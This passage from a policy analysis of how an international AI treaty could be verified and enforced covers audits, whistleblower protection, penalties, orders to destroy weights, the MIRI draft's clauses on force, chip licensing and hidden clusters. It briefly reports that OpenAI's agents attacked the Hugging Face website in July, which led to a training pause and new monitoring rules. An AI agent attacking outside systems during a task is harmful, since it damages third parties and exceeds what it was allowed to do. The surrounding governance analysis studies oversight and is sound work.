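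Those records include code, data, logs and the copies of the weights that developers save during training. If developers had to keep them for, say, five years, a missing log would itself be a violation, and deleting the evidence would no longer be a safe way to hide prohibited training. Developers may already be moving towards better records. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post from September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI admits that a full safety case, a rigorous evidence-based argument like those used in aviation, is still an aspiration. Stored records are also a target for spies, so the inspectorate would have to let each country keep its own under seal.

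**Audits.** METR's work at Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn with a developer's cooperation. Over 11 weeks, a small team with limited access reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

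Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A treaty would make this problem worse, because the governments receiving the audit would include the developer's foreign rivals. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the treaty's technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese laboratory that opened its records would have to assume that American intelligence officers would read them, and an American laboratory would have to assume the same of Chinese officers.

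Article X of the draft forbids members to dismiss, imprison or harass whistleblowers, and voids contracts that forbid people to report violations. Members must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and help them travel safely. Mistreating a whistleblower is itself a violation. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear safeguards system has no explicit protection for whistleblowers.

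A small increase in each person's willingness to talk can greatly raise the chance that someone reports a secret run. Suppose 50 people know about the run, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 40 per cent. If protection raises each person's chance to 3 per cent, the chance of at least one report rises to about 78 per cent. In the earlier deterrence formula, with a gain of 100 and a recoverable share of 80 per cent, this lowers the required penalty from roughly 170 to roughly 50.

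The calculation assumes that the 50 people decide independently, which is optimistic because a security service can frighten a whole team at once. Asylum also does little for someone who cannot leave the country. Scher and colleagues mention rewards as another option but warn that governments might see rewards as paying citizens to defect.

### When the findings are ambiguous

Inspectors will often find suspicious but inconclusive evidence. A 2026 disagreement over Anthropic's own safety threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress shows that this can happen even when a developer cooperates. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI automating the work is a plausible cause.

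In August, Anthropic said in a public document that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

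A treaty tribunal would have had trouble calling the August statement false, although the statement left out uncertainty that a rival government would have wanted to know about. Operations are easier to count than research speed is to measure, but a developer that declares 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and measures its compute to within 5 per cent could still be on either side of the limit. Negotiators could therefore require closer inspection of every run above, say, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

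Several independent warning signs are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose 1 in 100 data centres has a hidden banned training run, and each warning sign appears at 90 per cent of those sites and 5 per cent of the others. The table uses these invented figures to show how likely a site is to be in violation as the number of signs grows.

| Independent warning signs at the site | Chance of a violation |
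|---|---|
| None checked yet | 1% |
| One | 15% |
| Two | 77% |
| Three | 98% |

The main benefit of the six largely independent verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe is that one sign of a violation justifies a question and two probably justify an inspection. But the signs have to be independent. An unusual but legal project might raise the power draw, make the network data hard to interpret and make staff reluctant to answer questions. The three signs together would then imply a probability of violation much lower than 98 per cent.

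A treaty also has to specify what happens while the doubt lasts. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and changed its procedures after its agents attacked the website Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new monitoring tools are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation.

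Treaty members could accept a slower version of this rule and pause a suspicious run until they had explained it. For a cluster of chips that cost $300 million and last four years, five idle days would waste about $1 million. That loss is small compared with the harm of missing a banned run, but a hostile member could abuse the rule by making repeated accusations. Twenty accusations a year, each with a five-day pause, would keep the cluster idle for 100 days. If the model is already complete, the equivalent is to suspend its use, which costs more when thousands of customers depend on it.

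Some governments will refuse to explain at all. Baker and colleagues observe that other governments could presume a refusal indicates a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that a treaty could define refusal as a violation in itself. This gives the other members a legal basis to respond, but a government may refuse simply because the building also contains military secrets. Members should therefore respond first with penalties they can reverse, such as a freeze on chip deliveries.

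### Penalties against a great power

Most penalties are at least plausible against a company or a small state. A violation by the United States or China would be harder to punish, because the MIRI draft relies on those two countries to lead enforcement.

The draft allows its governing council to call for sanctions. Members can also appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Other governments could impose sanctions on their own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and North Korea's economy is tiny compared with China's. Sanctions on China or the United States would do far more damage to the countries imposing them than sanctions on North Korea do, so a violator would have good reason to doubt that those countries would carry out the threat.

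**Loss of chips or markets.** Cutting off the supply of new chips costs the enforcing countries less than a general trade embargo, and it is a strong threat to countries that cannot make advanced chips. China is less vulnerable because it makes some of its own and is already under American export controls. The United States depends on factories in Taiwan, but Taiwan is very unlikely to cut off its main protector. A chip embargo also leaves the violator with the finished model and the chips that trained it, so it mainly threatens the next model. The threat of losing foreign customers also depends on the violator. It would worry a company that relies on foreign sales but would barely affect a ministry of defence.

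Members could pay a deposit in advance into an account in a neutral country and forfeit it if a panel found a violation. The penalty would then not depend on governments being willing to impose it later, because the violator would already have given up control of the money. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a recoverable share of 80 per cent, the earlier formula gives a penalty of 1.2 times the gain, or $12 billion for a violation worth $10 billion. If the account paid interest, an honest member would lose little by taking part.

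For a military lead that a government values at $1 trillion, the deposit would have to be $1.2 trillion, which no government would hand over. In 2022, Western governments froze a smaller sum, roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and Russia continued its war in Ukraine. However, Russia had not posted that money as a deposit and may not have expected to lose it, so the case is weak evidence of whether the threat of a known loss would have deterred the invasion.

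Members could post hardware as collateral instead. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could discourage withdrawal by moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a member left. Losing the hardware would directly reduce a violator's ability to train and run models. But each great power would have to trust the host not to seize the chips under pressure from the other.

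**Release from the limits.** If one member trains a banned model, the treaty can free the others to train one of the same size. Governments are more likely to carry out this threat than any other, because they gain a model by doing so. The violator keeps its model but loses its lead, so the threat works best against a government that broke the treaty to get ahead.

The threat to match a violator's training run is weakest in an agreement meant to prevent loss of control, because a second such model would add to the danger and the violator could reasonably expect the other members to hesitate. Negotiators could limit the danger by allowing each member only one matching run under inspection, but a large gap in abilities might tempt members to exceed that limit.

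### Orders to destroy the weights

An order to destroy the weights would require the violator to erase every copy of the model, including compressed versions and those saved during training, as well as any smaller model it had trained on the banned model's outputs. Inspectors can check part of this. They can show that a particular disk no longer holds the weights by filling it with random data and reading the data back, which leaves no room for anything else.

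They would have to do the same with every disk that the violator might have used, and one portable disk can hold a model the size of Kimi K3. The violator could also have encrypted the file so that it looked like random noise. If inspectors search a country and find no copies, the government may be honest or may have hidden them well. Inspectors can verify that the copies they know about were destroyed, but nobody can prove that no others remain.

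The order may still take away much of the model's value, because a hidden copy is less useful than an open one. If the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3 were comparable to H100s, they could run about 600 copies on the same assumptions as before, instead of the full cluster's 96,000. That is a reduction of more than 99 per cent, although 600 copies programming or hacking without rest could still be dangerous.

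To use the model more widely, the violator would need large data centres that inspectors may visit, and more people would have to know that their government was committing a second violation. The order's effectiveness therefore depends mostly on how well inspectors can check large clusters afterwards. The hidden copy also becomes less valuable as permitted models improve. These limits don't apply once the developer has published the weights.

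### The response clauses in the MIRI draft

The draft by MIRI's Technical Governance Team combines several of these measures in a timetable. Under Article XI, a member that suspects another notifies both that member and the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body. The accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. They think even five may be too long.

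If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Once the council approves it, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, other members may search people and vehicles leaving the site. No member has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

At its fastest, the procedure would bring inspectors to the site in about six days. If the response takes 60 days, other states must discover the imaginary run by day 171 to stop it before it ends on day 231. A six-day response would move that deadline to day 225, which would help with violations discovered late in training, provided the inspectors can halt the run when they arrive.

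Approving a challenge inspection is likely to take longer than carrying it out. The council must approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. In the version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Article X* requires only a majority. A majority of a two-member council is both members, so the change would matter only if the council were larger.

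If the council establishes a violation, it can order more monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". Deleting a model is not on the list, although a restriction on AI activities could presumably forbid its use.

Article XII defines Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them if it has credible evidence that anyone, including a state outside the treaty, is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the rules, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, must come after milder steps such as trade restrictions and visa bans. The member must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not use the action to seize territory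 or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

The council reviews each action, but the article does not require its approval beforehand. A government would therefore need the council's consensus to send inspectors into a data centre but not to bomb it. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling. They also argue that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. That may be true, but a treaty that makes force easier to authorise than an inspection gives an impatient government a legal argument for using it.

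The promise not to retaliate is the least believable part of the draft. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but both leading AI powers do. A government that had just lost its most valuable data centres to a foreign attack would face strong pressure to respond, even if it had promised not to. The threat of attack might therefore deter small states but do little to restrain the two countries most able to build a dangerous model.

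Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could leave the threat of military action implicit, as similar agreements often do, but they think stating it clearly makes it more effective. They want military action available as a last resort so that the treaty also restrains leaders who wrongly believe superintelligence would benefit them. Vague threats can be dangerous too, because a government may cross a line it did not know was there. MIRI researchers had already treated this as an unsettled problem in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda with a section on how to make a "Threat of Sabotage" more stable.

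Force also becomes less useful after training. A strike a month after the imaginary run ended would destroy chips that the violator needs to run the model at scale, but it might miss a copy on a disk in another city. The attacker would run the same risk of war as with a strike during training, for a smaller and less certain gain. Under the article, an action ends once the chips or other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) have been verifiably surrendered or destroyed. If weights count as such an asset, nobody can verify that the condition has been met, and the attacker could claim it still had reason to continue.

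A violator could instead leave the treaty. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. The state remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. The clause would be hard to enforce against a great power that already had a banned model, and the violator could use the model throughout the notice period.

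### What each obligation deters, recovers and misses

The table assumes that other states discover the violation after training has ended.

| Obligation | What it deters | What it recovers | Risks it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on public release | Training for profit or prestige | Future revenue, unless the developer has published the weights | Secret use, escapes during testing |
| Ban on large-scale commercial use | Quiet sale of the model | Future revenue | Research and military use |
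| Ban on secret internal use | Little, unless insiders talk or inspectors can check inference | Further help from the model, but not the lead already gained | Small-scale use |
| Disclosure duties | False accounts of training, by making lies easier to prove | Nothing directly, but they make penalties easier to justify | Hidden clusters, accidents in declared runs |
| Sanctions, loss of chips or markets | Violations by companies and smaller states | Part of the next model's advantage | Great powers, military projects |
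| Deposits | Violations worth less than the deposit | Money or hardware | Violators who expect a decisive lead |
| Release of other members from their limits | Attempts to get ahead | The balance between states | Loss of control, which a second model makes more likely |
| Order to destroy the weights | Training for large-scale use | Most use at scale, if inspectors can check large clusters | Hidden copies, published weights, knowledge the staff keep |
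| Protective Actions | Violations by states that cannot strike back | Chips, and the model if no copy exists elsewhere | Copied weights, and the danger of war |

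## Design studies: what chip controls can stop before training ends

Most penalties are much less effective once a violator has copied the weights, so several researchers would rather prevent a dangerous model from being built. In a strong version of this view, only controls on AI chips can do that. Code and weights are easy to hide, but a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories can make.

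### The training and chip rules in the MIRI draft

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets different rules for training runs of different sizes:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report and approval before the start, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

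The last rule is mainly for models older than the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had public weights. A treaty could not stop people from running those models, but it could stop developers from improving them much. The same rule would limit how much a violator could improve a hidden copy of a banned model.

A developer planning a run in the monitored range must give the treaty's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and must then approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if its abilities look worrying. Under the version of Article IV on the If Anyone Builds It website, a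 run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

Approval has to come before training starts because large clusters are fast. At half speed, the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in 33 minutes and 10²⁴ in a little over two days. Inspectors who learned of the run a week after it began would be too late to keep it under the limit.

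Within 120 days, members must place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, so that inspectors know where the chips are and can monitor them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small hidden cluster could therefore carry out a run they should have reported, but would struggle to complete a banned one.

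Inspectors monitor new chips from the factory onward, and any factory they cannot monitor must stop making them. They also continuously monitor how owners use their chips in declared facilities. If inspectors cannot tell whether a cluster is being used for prohibited work, the owner must switch it off.

Scher and colleagues want to stop training before a dangerous model exists, so that governments do not also have to control inference. They count models that can automate much of AI research as dangerous, because such a model could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for a shortage of chips.

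Leaving the chips in place also makes breakout easier. A country that expelled the inspectors could start training almost at once. If members had dismantled their chips and factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft leaves the chips in place despite this risk so that people can keep using existing AI.

### How Shavit's design finds a banned run

Shavit's design would leave chips running but make it hard to lie about how they had been used. It starts with an international register of who owns each chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory, and records a hash of that copy. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in false weights just before each copy. In his examples, each chip does this about once every ten days.

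The developer stores the copied weights and a record of the training, which includes the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register, examine them for tampering and read the hashes. The developer must then produce a training record that leads to those weights. To test the record, a computer cluster that both sides trust repeats a few short stretches of the training and compares the results. The inspectors never see the weights or data. If the record is genuine, it shows how large the run was.

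A false record should be hard to construct because the weights depend on all the training that came before them. But researchers have fooled earlier versions of this test, and Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem. To stop a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones, he would require every run to start from random numbers that inspectors can recalculate from a short seed.

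Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. If they want a probability p of catching a banned run within T days, the number of chips they have to sample in that time is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − u × (1 − e^(−f × T)))

where f is the number of copies a chip makes per day and u is the smallest share of the owner's chips that could perform the prohibited amount of computation in T days. For an owner of 100,000 H100s and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, u is 3.9 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days then requires 62 chips a month. With the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, it requires about 630.

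Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, if the limit on training runs were around 10²⁵ FLOP. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP would raise the number needed to roughly 2,300. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice the limit, because inspectors are unlikely to find a copy of the model's weights made in the last few hours of a run that went slightly over.

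This design does not block training runs. The firmware records the weights without stopping the chip, and inspectors may not read the log until months later. Even if continuous sampling exposes a run early, someone still has to stop it. Shavit assumes that a violator will cheat only if it can still appear innocent. This assumption fits a company afraid of losing customers better than a government hoping for a decisive lead.

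### Locked chips and locked models

Harack and colleagues examine the timing of verification, distinguishing when a developer applies a rule, when it commits itself to an account of what it did, when the other side checks that account, and when enforcement happens. Inspectors generally want short gaps between these steps, so that a violator has less time to benefit. The developer may prefer longer gaps, which can ease its worries about exposing sensitive data. Both sides may still choose quick checks, since frequent evidence of good behaviour makes cooperation more stable.

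A licensing system, in which chips work at full speed only while they have a valid digital licence, can move the check to before training starts. Intel already sells some processors with features that customers unlock in a similar way. In the version Harack and colleagues call "greenlighting", the developer submits its training plan to a facility that both sides have inspected. If the plan complies with the agreement, the facility issues a licence that unlocks the hardware. Inspectors would still need logs or live monitoring to confirm that the chips were being used for the approved plan.

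Short licences also limit the damage from a false plan. If licences lasted a week and inspectors discovered the hypothetical run just after a renewal, it could perform another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the chips stopped. A missed renewal would not prove cheating, because AI chips often break down.

The study also describes an option between blocking a training run and punishing it afterwards. The training hardware encrypts the weights before releasing them, using one key from the developer and one from the other side, so neither can read them alone. The encrypted model goes to a neutral data centre, where programs both sides have agreed on test it and check how the developer trained it. If the model passes, the other side hands over its key, and the developer decrypts its own copy without the other side ever seeing the weights.

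If the lock holds, it nearly solves the problem of late evidence, because the developer has no usable model to copy or publish while the checks continue. The developer also has a reason to answer questions quickly, because the hypothetical run would use up about $47 million worth of its chips' four-year life, and the developer would have to repeat it if a dispute ended the agreement. In the earlier deterrence formula, certain detection and a recoverable share of 100 per cent make a violation unprofitable without further penalty.

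The lock depends on confidential computing, a feature that hides data even from the chip's owner. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A developer could also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers, because these would be unencrypted when they left the hardware. The hardware would therefore have to prevent most use of the model until the checks were done. Otherwise the developer could use an unfinished model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

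| Control | When the check happens | Effect on a banned run |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for an approved plan | Before training | The chips stay locked |
| Inspectors and live monitoring | During training | Inspectors can have the power cut |
| Shavit's chip logs | During training or months later | None until somebody acts on the findings |
| Weights encrypted with two keys | After training, before use | The developer cannot use the model |

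Strict control at one stage can make later stages easier to govern. For example, large clusters built for inference could block any model that inspectors had not approved. A violator that had copied a banned model could then use it only on other hardware. Harack and colleagues consider this restriction fairly realistic because so few companies supply the chips for these clusters, although many untracked chips already exist.

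### What is ready now

Few of these controls are ready for use between rival states. The six verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe, which they call "layers", each face an obstacle:

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own work for confidential analysis | Secure designs do not exist yet, and owners may have to replace old chips |
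| Network taps | Devices record traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Nobody can yet confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total work, and trusted computers repeat part of what the owner declared | Owners might fake records, and tamper-proof enclosures need development |
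| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report a violation | Only a few loyal people may know |
| Interviews | Employees give inconsistent answers | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but researchers still have to build most of the equipment and test it against attacks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that chip-based metering, cryptographic proof of training and hardware enforcement do not yet exist at the standard governments would need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could resist a capable state with much to lose if caught. They hope retrofitting existing chips would then take another one or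 two years.

Engineers began testing parts of these systems in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips that uses network taps and repeats declared work to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, which should make the results more useful than a demonstration by the manufacturer. Both projects are far smaller than a 10,000-chip cluster.

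*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture all traffic entering or leaving an AI cluster for later checks, but so far offers only a schematic design. In the meantime, export controls could provide practice with methods that could later support an international agreement. For example, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests estimating a chip's location from how quickly it answers trusted servers, and auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer.

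Physical access can replace some of the missing technology. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the study by Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. They would still have trouble telling permitted inference from banned training. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. The MIRI draft's rule on unverifiable chips would have the same effect. Inspectors can easily confirm that a data centre has no power, but customers would lose the AI services that ran there.

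Limiting the connections between chips might allow some of those services to continue, since inference does not need the constant exchange of data that training does. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones, which could answer users' questions but not efficiently join a larger training run. The method needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. However, a single group of 128 H100s at half speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. It would need about five years to reach 10²⁵, so the method suits the higher limit much better.

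### Hidden chips and scattered training

Every control described so far applies only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible as limits fall, because inspectors can shut down a known facility and only a few companies make the essential parts of new chips. They expect finding hidden chips to become impractical much sooner. They cannot rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

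Smaller clusters can fit in many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. A program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all the smaller ones. Smuggling has also made sales records less reliable. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025.

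The table shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach the MIRI draft's limit. Its figures are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption of low-precision arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as the arithmetic assumed for the imaginary run.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Difficulty of finding them, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About a day | Probably fairly easy |
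| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Becoming quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

About 32 hidden H100s could break the 10²⁴ limit within a year, while breaking a 10²⁵ limit would take about 320. Under the lower limit, inspectors would therefore have to look for clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary office building.

A violator could also spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together on a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which scattered training is almost as efficient as training in one place. The MIRI draft counts chips as one cluster if their owners network them to work together. That closes the legal loophole, but inspectors still have to discover the connection.

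### Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take only 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP two years from now. Sixteen H100s could then produce it in 81 days instead of two years. To keep the original protection, negotiators would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 H100s to fewer than two.

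Newer estimates mostly support a factor of about three a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several. In one, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for initial training halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. A later estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is 3.22 a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It is based on the falling price of running open-weight models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

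The fastest estimated rate, which also has the weakest support, comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The paper looks for newer models that match older ones with less computation and finds a median improvement of about tenfold a year. Individual estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper calls its method quite unreliable. The table applies these rates to a result that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today.

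| Yearly efficiency gain | Computation needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 months |
| 2.7 times | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 101 days |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 20 days |
| 10 times | 10²² FLOP | 1 week |

At the fastest rate, a developer could match today's banned models after two years without crossing the threshold for reporting a run.

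Small training runs may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to the transformer (the design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help large runs more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might have improved efficiency only 20-fold, compared with a common estimate of 22,000-fold. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred million times larger, so the finding is little reassurance about a hidden cluster of 100 chips.

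Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention could make a treaty's limits obsolete before inspectors noticed. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

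The draft would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms. This is hard to verify with chip controls, because a researcher can have an important idea without using many chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready, and others may turn out to be undesirable. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. That makes verification more manageable, but those people could face years of surveillance. Within a few years, limits on chips would depend heavily on evidence from people.

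### What it takes to stop a run

Governments can sometimes stop a dangerous training run in time without chip controls, provided the company obeys them. For example, a regulator that learns of a run from an employee can order the company to end it. OpenAI voluntarily stopped its most capable training runs in September 2026, without a treaty or special chips.

The claim is more convincing when a government itself wants the model, because it can ignore an order and keep inspectors out but cannot use a properly locked chip without a licence. Even then, evidence from people may matter as much as the lock. Suppose the developer had obtained weekly licences for the imaginary run by submitting a false plan, and an engineer revealed this on day 80. If the other side refused the next licence, the chips would stop by day 87, after about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, rather than on day 140 as in the earlier example.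 The lock would shorten the response, but inspectors would know to use it only because of the engineer's disclosure.

The developer would keep an unfinished model nearly four times over the limit unless the hardware had also encrypted the weights. To prevent the violation altogether, the other side would have had to recognise the false plan before issuing the first licence.

A government could also expel the inspectors and try to break the locks. If the locks held, its licensed chips would stop working within a week, leaving it with only whatever chips it had hidden. Other members would then have to choose between sanctions, a matching training run and the MIRI draft's more forceful measures. Their time to decide would depend on how quickly the violator's engineers could break the locks, which no one can yet estimate from tests on a few racks.
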